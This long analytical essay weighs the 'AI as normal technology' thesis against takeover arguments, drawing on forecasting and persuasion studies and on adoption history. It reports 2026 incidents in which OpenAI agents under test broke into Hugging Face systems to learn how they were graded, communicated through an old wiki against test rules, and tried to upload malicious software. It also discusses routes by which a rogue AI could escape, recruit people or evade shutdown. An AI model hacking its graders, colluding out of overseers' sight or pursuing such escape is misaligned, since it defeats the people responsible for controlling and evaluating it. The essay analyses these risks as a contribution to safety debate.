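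Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts this at two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour:

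increase in labour = (increase in the pace of better methods)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Discoveries also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

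Much depends on that "if". The observed doubling suggests that improvements have been coming sooner, but not that they will keep doing so. The square in Cotra's formula comes from an assumption about how labour and computing power combine. Staff may also overrate the help they get from AI. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single step up rather than a lasting increase in the pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

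AI's part in research has so far grown without a single dramatic moment, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But their September 2025 guide also said that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and that more research problems stood in the way than they had realised. If METR is even roughly right, AI was then about to start substantially speeding up its own development at one of the leading companies.

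### From the book to the 2026 keynote

The authors have gradually given self-improvement a larger place in their argument. In the book, they treated it as one more stage in the long automation of programming. In the 2025 essay, they allowed that it might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", though they thought a gradual increase more likely. In the main text of the guide, they said that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the decisive bottlenecks are external, self-improvement should make little difference to whether the thesis is true.

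Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, he said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He took self-improvement seriously but was not "losing sleep over it" because, he said, no milestone reached in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

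This exception makes the thesis easier to defend but narrower. The thesis also fails to address the possibility that progress could speed up enormously without any discontinuity, as Alexander says and as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest may be happening. Narayanan's reassurance about jobs does not address it either. Employers need time to reorganise work around a new technology, but a loss of control could begin inside an AI company before any job outside it had changed.

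## Capability versus power: people equipped with AI against AI acting alone

Even if AI speeds up its own development and leaves human researchers far behind, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to take power from people, because people would have AI too. They make this argument in the "Rogue AI?" section of *AI Snake Oil* and develop it in the 2025 essay under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They write that if the argument is right, controlling advanced AI becomes a much more tractable problem.

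### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises.

1. People owe their power over the world to technology and organisation more than to their brains.
2. AI is one more technology, so it adds to that power.
3. Whatever an AI system can do, people who use AI can do as well.

The conclusion is that AI acting alone will not be "more capable than people acting with the help of AI", in the book's words.

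The evidence for the first premise comes from prehistory. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, the book describes prehistoric people as only slightly better than animals at shaping their environment. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet people can now alter the planet's climate, so better brains can't explain the difference. Lee explains the role of organisation. A few thousand years ago, some societies grew large enough to support specialists in mining and metalworking, which gave them better tools and weapons than their neighbours. Modern societies have thousands of people doing specialised work such as building aircraft carriers.

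This history shows that brains alone are not enough, but they still matter. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to invent metalworking and have not done it. Something about human brains let people accumulate technology, though this took a very long time. An AI system would not have to wait as long, because it can learn from everything people have written about technology and use existing tools.

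Lee's account of specialisation gives more support to AI Snake Oil's case. A system acting alone would have no mines, chip factories or power stations, and no workers to run them. To keep running, it would need a great many robots or cooperative people.

### Why the authors prefer "power" to "intelligence"

Kapoor and Narayanan define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Capability is what a system is able to do, and how much power it gives the system depends on the system's circumstances. A model that is very good at transferring money can't transfer any from a computer with no network connection. If it had the password to a bank's payment system, the same model could do enormous harm with the same capability.

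Narayanan said on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in April 2025 that power is a property of both the AI system and the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control" (Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). People can therefore limit the danger from a capable system by deciding what it is allowed to access.

The idea reached a larger audience on 9 October 2026, when Narayanan was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein built the episode around the question of what kind of technology AI is. It might be an "alien mind", or a new species that will change society so completely that comparisons with past technologies fail. Or it might be similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people already have a guide for dealing with it.

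Klein's question directly concerns the second premise. Electricity adds to human power because it has no aims of its own, whereas even a very powerful new species would not automatically do so.

The episode's title can also mean two things. The first is that intelligence is not the same as power, which is certainly true, since a brilliant prisoner is still in prison. The second is that intelligence is not a good way of getting power. Alexander rejects this claim, which is much harder to defend because a brilliant prisoner may be better than others at finding a weakness in the lock.

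Events in 2026 gave some support to Alexander's side. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got access to the internet. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI had set up the environment, but the agents' hacking skill let them reach beyond it. Their capability gave them power that nobody had meant them to have, though far too little to overthrow anyone.

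### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Kapoor and Narayanan begin their objection to the word "superintelligence" by arguing that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale. They are responding to a popular kind of chart that places animals and people along a line by intelligence, with future AI far beyond them all. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar objection on his blog, The Technium, where he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

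Alexander's favourite answer is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and others. It uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander similarly argues that a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, even though size is hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner. If size means weight, a hot-air balloon might have a negative size. If it means mass, a black hole a millimetre across could be as large as a planet.

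Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart were due to arrive in a few years, it would be useful to warn that something "more intelligent" was coming.

Comparing the capability of two systems doesn't require a single scale. One system is more capable than another if it does better at nearly every task that matters. We can't rank Mozart and Einstein this way, because they were good at different things, but we can rank Mozart above a tree shrew, even if the shrew is better at catching insects. Superintelligence as usually defined is coherent by this standard, though that doesn't show that anyone can build it.

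The authors also rely on rough comparisons. Power has many dimensions too, since a navy and a central bank have very different kinds, yet they rank modern people far above prehistoric ones in power. Their objection works better against attempts to read a number off the chart, such as how many times more intelligent than Einstein an AI will be.

Alexander isn't sure how much depends on this dispute, because the authors agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on this dispute.

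Kapoor and Narayanan's more important claim is that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences" into their own. One of Alexander's puzzles about size applies a version of this idea to a person standing on top of a train, who together with the train is in some sense larger than either alone. The person's safety, though, depends more on who is driving the train than on their combined size.

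### Copying the machine

There is a simple reason to believe the third premise. A person with an AI adviser can always do exactly what the AI recommends. Following the advice is one of the person's options, so if the person always picks the best option:

best result for a person with AI ≥ best result for the same AI alone

The reasoning is valid, but it applies to a conflict with a disobedient AI only if four further things are true.

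- The person's AI works as hard and as honestly for the person as a disobedient AI would work for its own ends.
- Involving a person does not cost much time or introduce many mistakes.
- The person's AI is about as good as the disobedient one and has enough computing power.
- The AI systems on the person's side don't join the other side.

Obedience is the hardest of these to take for granted. People may well defend themselves with copies of the same model that has gone wrong. Copies share the same training, so a fault in the goals of one is probably present in all of them. If a bank's security system runs on the same model that is trying to rob it, the bank can't assume the system is obedient just because it has behaved well so far.

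AI Snake Oil proposes relying on outside controls, but these put people equipped with AI at a disadvantage against AI acting alone. An AI system that may open only a few files is safer to use, but it is also less help against an opponent that ignores such limits. People would then have most of AI's capabilities, but not all of them.

### Human and computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. The world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Kasparov then promoted a new form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. People often call these teams "centaurs", after the half-human, half-horse creatures of myth.

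| Date | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Kasparov against Veselin Topalov, each with a computer | 3–3 |
| 2005 | Online tournament open to any combination of people and computers | Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers |
| 2014 | A similar tournament, the Freestyle Battle | Centaurs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42 |
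| 2017 | A later one, the Ultimate Challenge | A program playing alone came first |

A month before the 1998 match, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Once both could use computers to check for blunders, most of that advantage disappeared. The 2005 tournament is the best evidence for AI Snake Oil's case. The two amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were better at deciding which program to consult about which position. Kasparov concluded that working well with machines could matter more than skill at chess.

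This advantage lasted for some years and then faded. The totals for 2014 are weak evidence, because they depend on how many teams of each kind entered. By 2017 a person helped the program only slightly, if at all. Today a player who overrules a leading chess program is much more likely to make the move worse than better.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the human in a human-AI chess team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". They attribute this to AI's speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need quick reactions or long calculations at high speed. When a task does need them, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and leave people in charge of the whole. They therefore predict that AI will far outdo people at relatively few real-world mental tasks.

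Speed explains only part of what happened in chess. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that chose its moves without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. Its skill came mostly from judging positions well, which people had considered their own contribution.

Machines have also moved far ahead in fields other than chess. Scientists had worked for decades on predicting the shapes of proteins, a task with no time limit. On the hardest proteins, earlier methods had stalled at about 40 on a 100-point accuracy scale. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored close to 90 in 2020. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had spent years trying to prove without success.

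These cases count against the prediction that AI will rarely far outperform people, but they don't refute the third premise. Biologists use AlphaFold as a tool, and its accuracy has increased their power. A machine that is far better than people at a task can remain a tool as long as people still choose the task and can tell whether the results are good.

### When adding a person makes a team worse

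An example with invented numbers shows how a person can first help a team and later harm it. An AI system proposes a decision, and a person reviews it. When the AI is wrong, the person notices and corrects the mistake half of the time. When the AI is right, the person wrongly overrules it one time in ten. If the AI is right with probability a:

team's accuracy = 0.9 × a + 0.5 × (1 − a)

| AI alone is right | AI with a person is right | Effect of the person |
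|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 74% | +14 points |
| 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| 99% | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

Once the AI is right more than about 83 per cent of the time, a human reviewer whose skill stays the same does more harm than good, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more good decisions to wrongly overrule.

A more careful reviewer, who wrongly overruled only one good decision in a hundred, would still help until the AI was right about 98 per cent of the time. But as AI improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones people find hardest to notice, so the reviewer will probably catch fewer than half of them.

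The person could also stop reviewing and approve everything. The team would then be exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so the third premise would still be true. But matching the AI's accuracy this way would offer no protection, because the AI would be making all the decisions and nobody would be checking them.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that if a person has to approve every action, usually either that person starts approving without checking or the arrangement loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer arrangements in which people set the task, audit the system and step in when something looks wrong. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems precisely what people want and supervising the results. As an example, they cite the sociologist Karen Levy, who found that truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, guard the freight and deal with customers,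 and that machines will take over these tasks much later than motorway driving.

Companies will still be tempted to remove people from the process by letting AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish. AI Snake Oil calls this "an ever-present temptation" but predicts that the extra risk of accidents will act as a natural check. That check is strongest while AI makes frequent, visible mistakes, and it weakens as AI becomes more reliable and human review starts to cost more than it saves.

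Narayanan himself seems to expect people to defer to AI a good deal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which he described future AI systems that advise chief executives. On the post's reading, executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to such systems. The post asks whether "normal technology" is still the right name for that.

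One reasonable answer is that a chess team has only one goal, to win, but a company's owners must also decide what they want. An executive who accepts advice about how to cut costs can still refuse to close a factory. Keeping that choice is worth some loss of accuracy. But a disobedient system would not have to accept the same loss, so people's caution would put them at a disadvantage in any contest with it.

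### Who has the best AI and the most computing power

The third premise is also about timing. AI companies use their newest models themselves before they sell them, so for a while only a few hundred or a few thousand people have access to the most capable system in the world, and everyone else has an older one. The difference hardly matters if progress is slow, but if AI research speeds up as Alexander expects, a company's internal system could be much stronger than a public one that is only a few months older.

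Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, fears something like this. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises the view he gave, as a private citizen, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, unless development slows down, there could be a superintelligence within a year powerful enough to overthrow the government. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have such a range of abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

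Christiano's estimate is a personal judgement, with the weaknesses the authors find in all such figures, but it describes a situation that the third premise leaves out. Only the staff of the company that made the AI would have access to an equally good one, and it would be the same AI they couldn't trust. People outside the company would have trustworthy but weaker systems.

People have the advantage in computing power in most other situations. A model that escaped from a company would have to steal or rent chips, while companies and governments would still own nearly all of them. They could run far more copies of their own systems, switch off data centres, close accounts and repair the weaknesses that the escaped model used. This advantage shrinks if the disobedient system keeps working inside a large data centre while its owner pays to run it.

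Chess is again a rough comparison, with a player's pieces resembling power and skill resembling capability. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave up material or moves at the start of each. Komodo still won 2½–1½. With a large enough head start, Nakamura would have won easily. People have an enormous head start over any AI system because they own the factories, command the armies and write the laws. Nobody knows how much more capable than people an AI would have to be to overcome that.

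This head start supports AI Snake Oil's case better than its conclusion about capability does. AI Snake Oil argues that power matters more than capability, but then compares people and AI by capability. People could contain a more capable AI system if they had more power than it did. And an AI system that was less capable overall than people with AI could still do terrible damage if it were very good at one thing that people had failed to defend against.

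### AI systems that act together

In Understanding AI, Lee defends the chapter and objects to the picture of a war between most AI systems and most people, because if some systems went rogue, people would probably still have others to defend themselves with. A reader commented that the "good guy with an AI" argument was about as convincing as the "good guy with a gun" argument.

There is good reason to doubt that all AI systems would unite, because different companies train them for different purposes, and two systems that were both gathering resources would compete. But most people use models from a handful of companies, which makes a shared fault more likely than it would be among thousands of independent designs. If many systems failed to report what the others were doing, that would be dangerous even if they didn't hate people or share a plan.

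The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can cooperate without permission. Kapoor and Narayanan report that OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another, although the rules of their test restricted this. Other agents attacked a public software library and tried to upload malicious programs. All of these agents came from one company, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that systems from different companies would join forces against people, but much stronger evidence that defenders can't assume each AI system acts alone.

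People may not all be on the same side either. AI Snake Oil compares AI acting alone with people acting with AI, but an AI system seeking power could also work through people. It could pay them, deceive them or offer to help one group against another. How far AI could persuade people to act against their own interests is a separate dispute, but many would help in return for a salary. If a company's staff worked for such a system, believing that their orders came from their manager, it would have the technology and organisation that give people their power, according to the first premise.

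## Whether AI can far outperform people at forecasting and persuasion

An AI system that tried to gain power through people would have to predict their reactions and persuade some of them to help. The most specific predictions in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay are about these two skills. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with "simple automated tools", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

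AI could beat ordinary people at both tasks, or match experts, without contradicting either prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan also didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful.

### Why the authors expect people to keep up

Kapoor and Narayanan think that people are close to the limit of possible performance in both forecasting and persuasion. Their argument is based on irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance. Chess has no chance events, so a program that calculates further can keep improving long after it has passed the best people. But a scandal that nobody could have foreseen may decide an election. If trained forecasters already use nearly all the information available beforehand, a more intelligent forecaster can add little.

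The idea is less obvious for persuasion. It could mean that whether a person hands over their savings depends mostly on their debts, loyalties and suspicions, which even the best speaker can't change in an afternoon.

If the predictions are right, a power-seeking AI system could not reliably plan better than a government's analysts, and it would persuade people about as often as a good con artist does. A takeover by other means, such as hacking, would still be possible.

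### Whether the limit lies at the human level

Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think human ability has already reached that limit. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he points out that the most talented person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most talented person in a city of a million. Methods also improve. He argues that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits, someone in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. He makes the same argument about persuasion, saying that a person who had seen only their own village could not have imagined Ronald Reagan.

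This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says a record is final. It is weaker evidence of how much room is left, since sprinters also keep breaking records, but by hundredths of a second. Alexander partly concedes this, as he thinks that forecasting may have only a little room for improvement and that it was a well-chosen example.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in their September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology. They had never meant that irreducible error was a fixed number. Better polling makes elections easier to forecast, and so does better training, some of which may come from research done with AI. Because people use tools, progress in AI will often improve the performance of both people and AI. They also doubt that huge amounts of computation help much in forecasting, though they do in chess. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can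 achieve almost all the accuracy possible.

This deals with Alexander's history but makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best AI available, it can copy the AI's forecasts and never lose. The essay's phrase "simple automated tools" allows a fairer test, in which people have polling averages and spreadsheets but not the AI they are competing against.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

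The closest thing to such a test is a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus picked ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and they answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts and submitted their own in the last hour and a half. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

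The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

bot team's score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave an event a 60 per cent chance, the bots gave it 54 per cent, and it happened, the bots would score −10.5. The last column of the table converts each round's average score into an example like this.

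| Round | Bot team's average score | If the professionals gave the outcome 60%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead therefore fell from 20.03 points to 1.25 in about a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in the latest round, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5 per cent of the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots may really have been slightly better or slightly worse.

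The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots did much worse than the leaders, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, when AI held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best human's 621. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social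 and political questions.

Winning the Cup is impressive, but the Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than the professional tournament, because its human entrants compete as individuals and the winner of a large field usually needs some luck as well as skill.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. It converts a forecaster's average squared error into an index:

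index = 100 × (1 − √average squared error)

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the near-tie in July 2026. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute had to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'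 predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound, since the essay's prediction is about teams.

Some ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. So a system can do well on these questions by copying a human crowd's judgement. The Metaculus tournament is better evidence because both teams answered the same questions at almost the same time.

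### What a tie means for the forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and the tie in the best available test is consistent with that. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The last two rounds are compatible with this pattern, but equally compatible with AI continuing to improve past the human level. The change between the spring and summer rounds was far too small to distinguish these possibilities.

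The results also don't isolate geopolitics. Metaculus lists it as one of 17 categories in the spring round, alongside sport, space and cryptocurrencies, and doesn't say how many questions each category has. Its sample questions are about Tesla's deliveries, the price of petrol and global temperatures. Alexander calls the questions mostly geopolitical, but these examples don't support that. A bot team could be ahead on company results but behind on wars and elections without the overall score showing it.

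The debate is now about how much better than the best people AI could become. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman. He co-wrote a 2010 study of American football games and box-office takings in which prediction markets were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models.

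Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* answers that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep games close, for example with salary caps. In the football data, the markets' average squared error was 0.04 lower than that of someone who always guessed 50 per cent, while on Metaculus the professionals' was 0.13 lower. Alexander gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters. He also tries to estimate the limit, using comparisons such as how far chess programs have moved ahead of grandmasters. If a market gives 50 per cent to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent.

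Alexander admits these are rough guesses, but they make the dispute more concrete. They correspond to leads of roughly 8 to 22 points on Metaculus's scale. The upper figure is about equal to the professionals' lead over the bots in mid-2025, which most people would call meaningful. Even so, a forecaster who gives an event a 62 per cent chance when the market price implies 50 is far from knowing the future, and would often be wrong about how a government would respond to a plot.

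A system planning a takeover would need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Its skill at these may matter more than its accuracy on published questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things that researchers still have to test. AI forecasts are also faster and cheaper than human ones. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even if an AI system was no more accurate than such a team, it could therefore compare thousands of plans while the team worked on one.

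### Experiments on changing people's opinions

AI's record in persuasion looks stronger, but most experiments measure only what people say they think after reading a message or having a conversation.

In "On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4" (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people. The human opponents were ordinary participants with no training in debate.

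Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study that year, "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence". Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most heavily optimised system moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. The researchers did not compare the models with skilled human persuaders.

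Opinions about candidates seem harder to move. In "Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues", also from 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues asked about 2,300 Americans to discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of television advertisements in earlier elections. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

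None of this directly tests the essay's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. A person who changes their mind about a tax or a candidate gives nothing up, and the new opinion may suit their interests better than the old one. In a footnote to the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan criticize a Google DeepMind study on the same grounds. Some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion.

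### Experiments on acting against one's own interest

A few studies come closer. In "Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders", Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 Americans a quiz with bonuses for correct answers. Either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding argued for one of the answers, sometimes a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer a human recommended 59.9 per cent of the time. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers earned less.

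They did act against their own interest, but unknowingly and with only small sums at stake. Fraud victims also act unknowingly, so deception should count. But the human persuaders were again members of the public, so the experiment shows only that a 2024 model could mislead people better than a motivated amateur.

Gilad Gressel and colleagues studied a more realistic kind of deception in "Love, Lies, and Language Models", from December 2025. They imitated the start of a romance scam, in which a criminal spends weeks winning a stranger's trust before asking for money. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with both a human operator and an AI agent without knowing which was which. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded 46 per cent of the time and the human operators 18 per cent. This is the strongest evidence against the prediction, but with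 only 22 people, the difference is between about ten successes and four.

In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that deceptive emails written and personalised by AI worked as well as emails by human experts. In both groups, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on the link, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. Clicking on a link is a small mistake, and the AI was much weaker than today's, but of these experiments, only this one used the comparison group the essay specifies.

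AI has therefore beaten untrained people at several kinds of persuasion, but there is very little evidence about how it compares with trained people or whether it can persuade people to take actions that require sacrifice. Experience outside the laboratory is also mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, but that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots and AI companions had surprised most observers. Relationships with these chatbots can last for months, so a ten-minute experiment would miss their effects.

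Skill in a single conversation is also only part of the danger:

people persuaded = people contacted × share who agree

A con artist who succeeds with one person in a thousand has time to find only a few victims, but an AI system with the same success rate could contact a million people and find a thousand helpers. The prediction about persuasion could therefore be correct and still give little protection against a system that needed many helpers and could use anyone. It would give more protection if the system had to persuade one particular person, such as the engineer with the authority to shut it down.

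### Results that would settle the two predictions

For forecasting, a decisive test would give a team of trained people and an AI system the same geopolitical questions at the same time. The people could talk to one another and use simple software, and both sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a meaningful lead. The number of questions matters a great deal. The margin of error in Metaculus's spring round implies that scores typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real lead, the organisers would need roughly:

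questions = (2.8 × 18 / lead in points)²

Detecting a five-point lead would take about 100 geopolitical questions, and detecting a two-point lead would take about 640. If AI won two such contests by five points or more, the prediction would be false. If the teams stayed level for several years while AI kept improving at other work, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

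Persuasion is harder to test because researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their life savings. A good experiment could give participants a sum they would miss, perhaps a week's wages, and randomly assign either an AI system or an experienced salesperson to persuade each of them to give it up. If AI succeeded substantially more often, and other researchers repeated the result, the second prediction would fail. Evidence about larger losses would have to come from crime. Police and banks could compare how often AI-run and human-run scams succeed per person contacted, if they could tell them apart.

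## Whether slow adoption limits the danger

An AI system's effects depend on who uses it and for what, however well it forecasts or persuades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the most consequential kinds of work, even if its abilities improve much faster. If they are right, governments and companies should have time to notice and correct problems. Alexander disputes that AI will spread slowly. He also thinks slow adoption would matter little, because the few organisations at the centre of his scenario are already using AI.

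### From a language model to personal software

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require new habits, kinds of organisation and laws.

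Narayanan followed one example through all four stages in World Bank conference slides based on his work with Kapoor. The table combines that example with the measures and speed limits that the two give for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
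| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of whether it helps people do real work | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | Individuals use AI to make simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Diffusion | "Extreme personalization" of software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

Suppose a florist uses such an editor to make an app that plans deliveries. The florist first has to learn to describe the app and to tell whether it works. Much more has to change before most small businesses can replace the software they buy with software made just for them. Somebody has to repair the app when it breaks, the tax office has to accept its records, and insurers have to decide who pays if it leaks customers' addresses.

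The stages also affect one another. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so developers need people to use one product before they can build a much better one.

AI Snake Oil's main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had done little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

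A company can release an improved chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in a day without building a new factory. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it mostly makes diffusion *feel* faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear about it. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to make such decisions.

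### How a slow chain could reduce risk

The guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, links the four stages to safety. It says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the long path from capability to impact gives society many chances to intervene. It concludes that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

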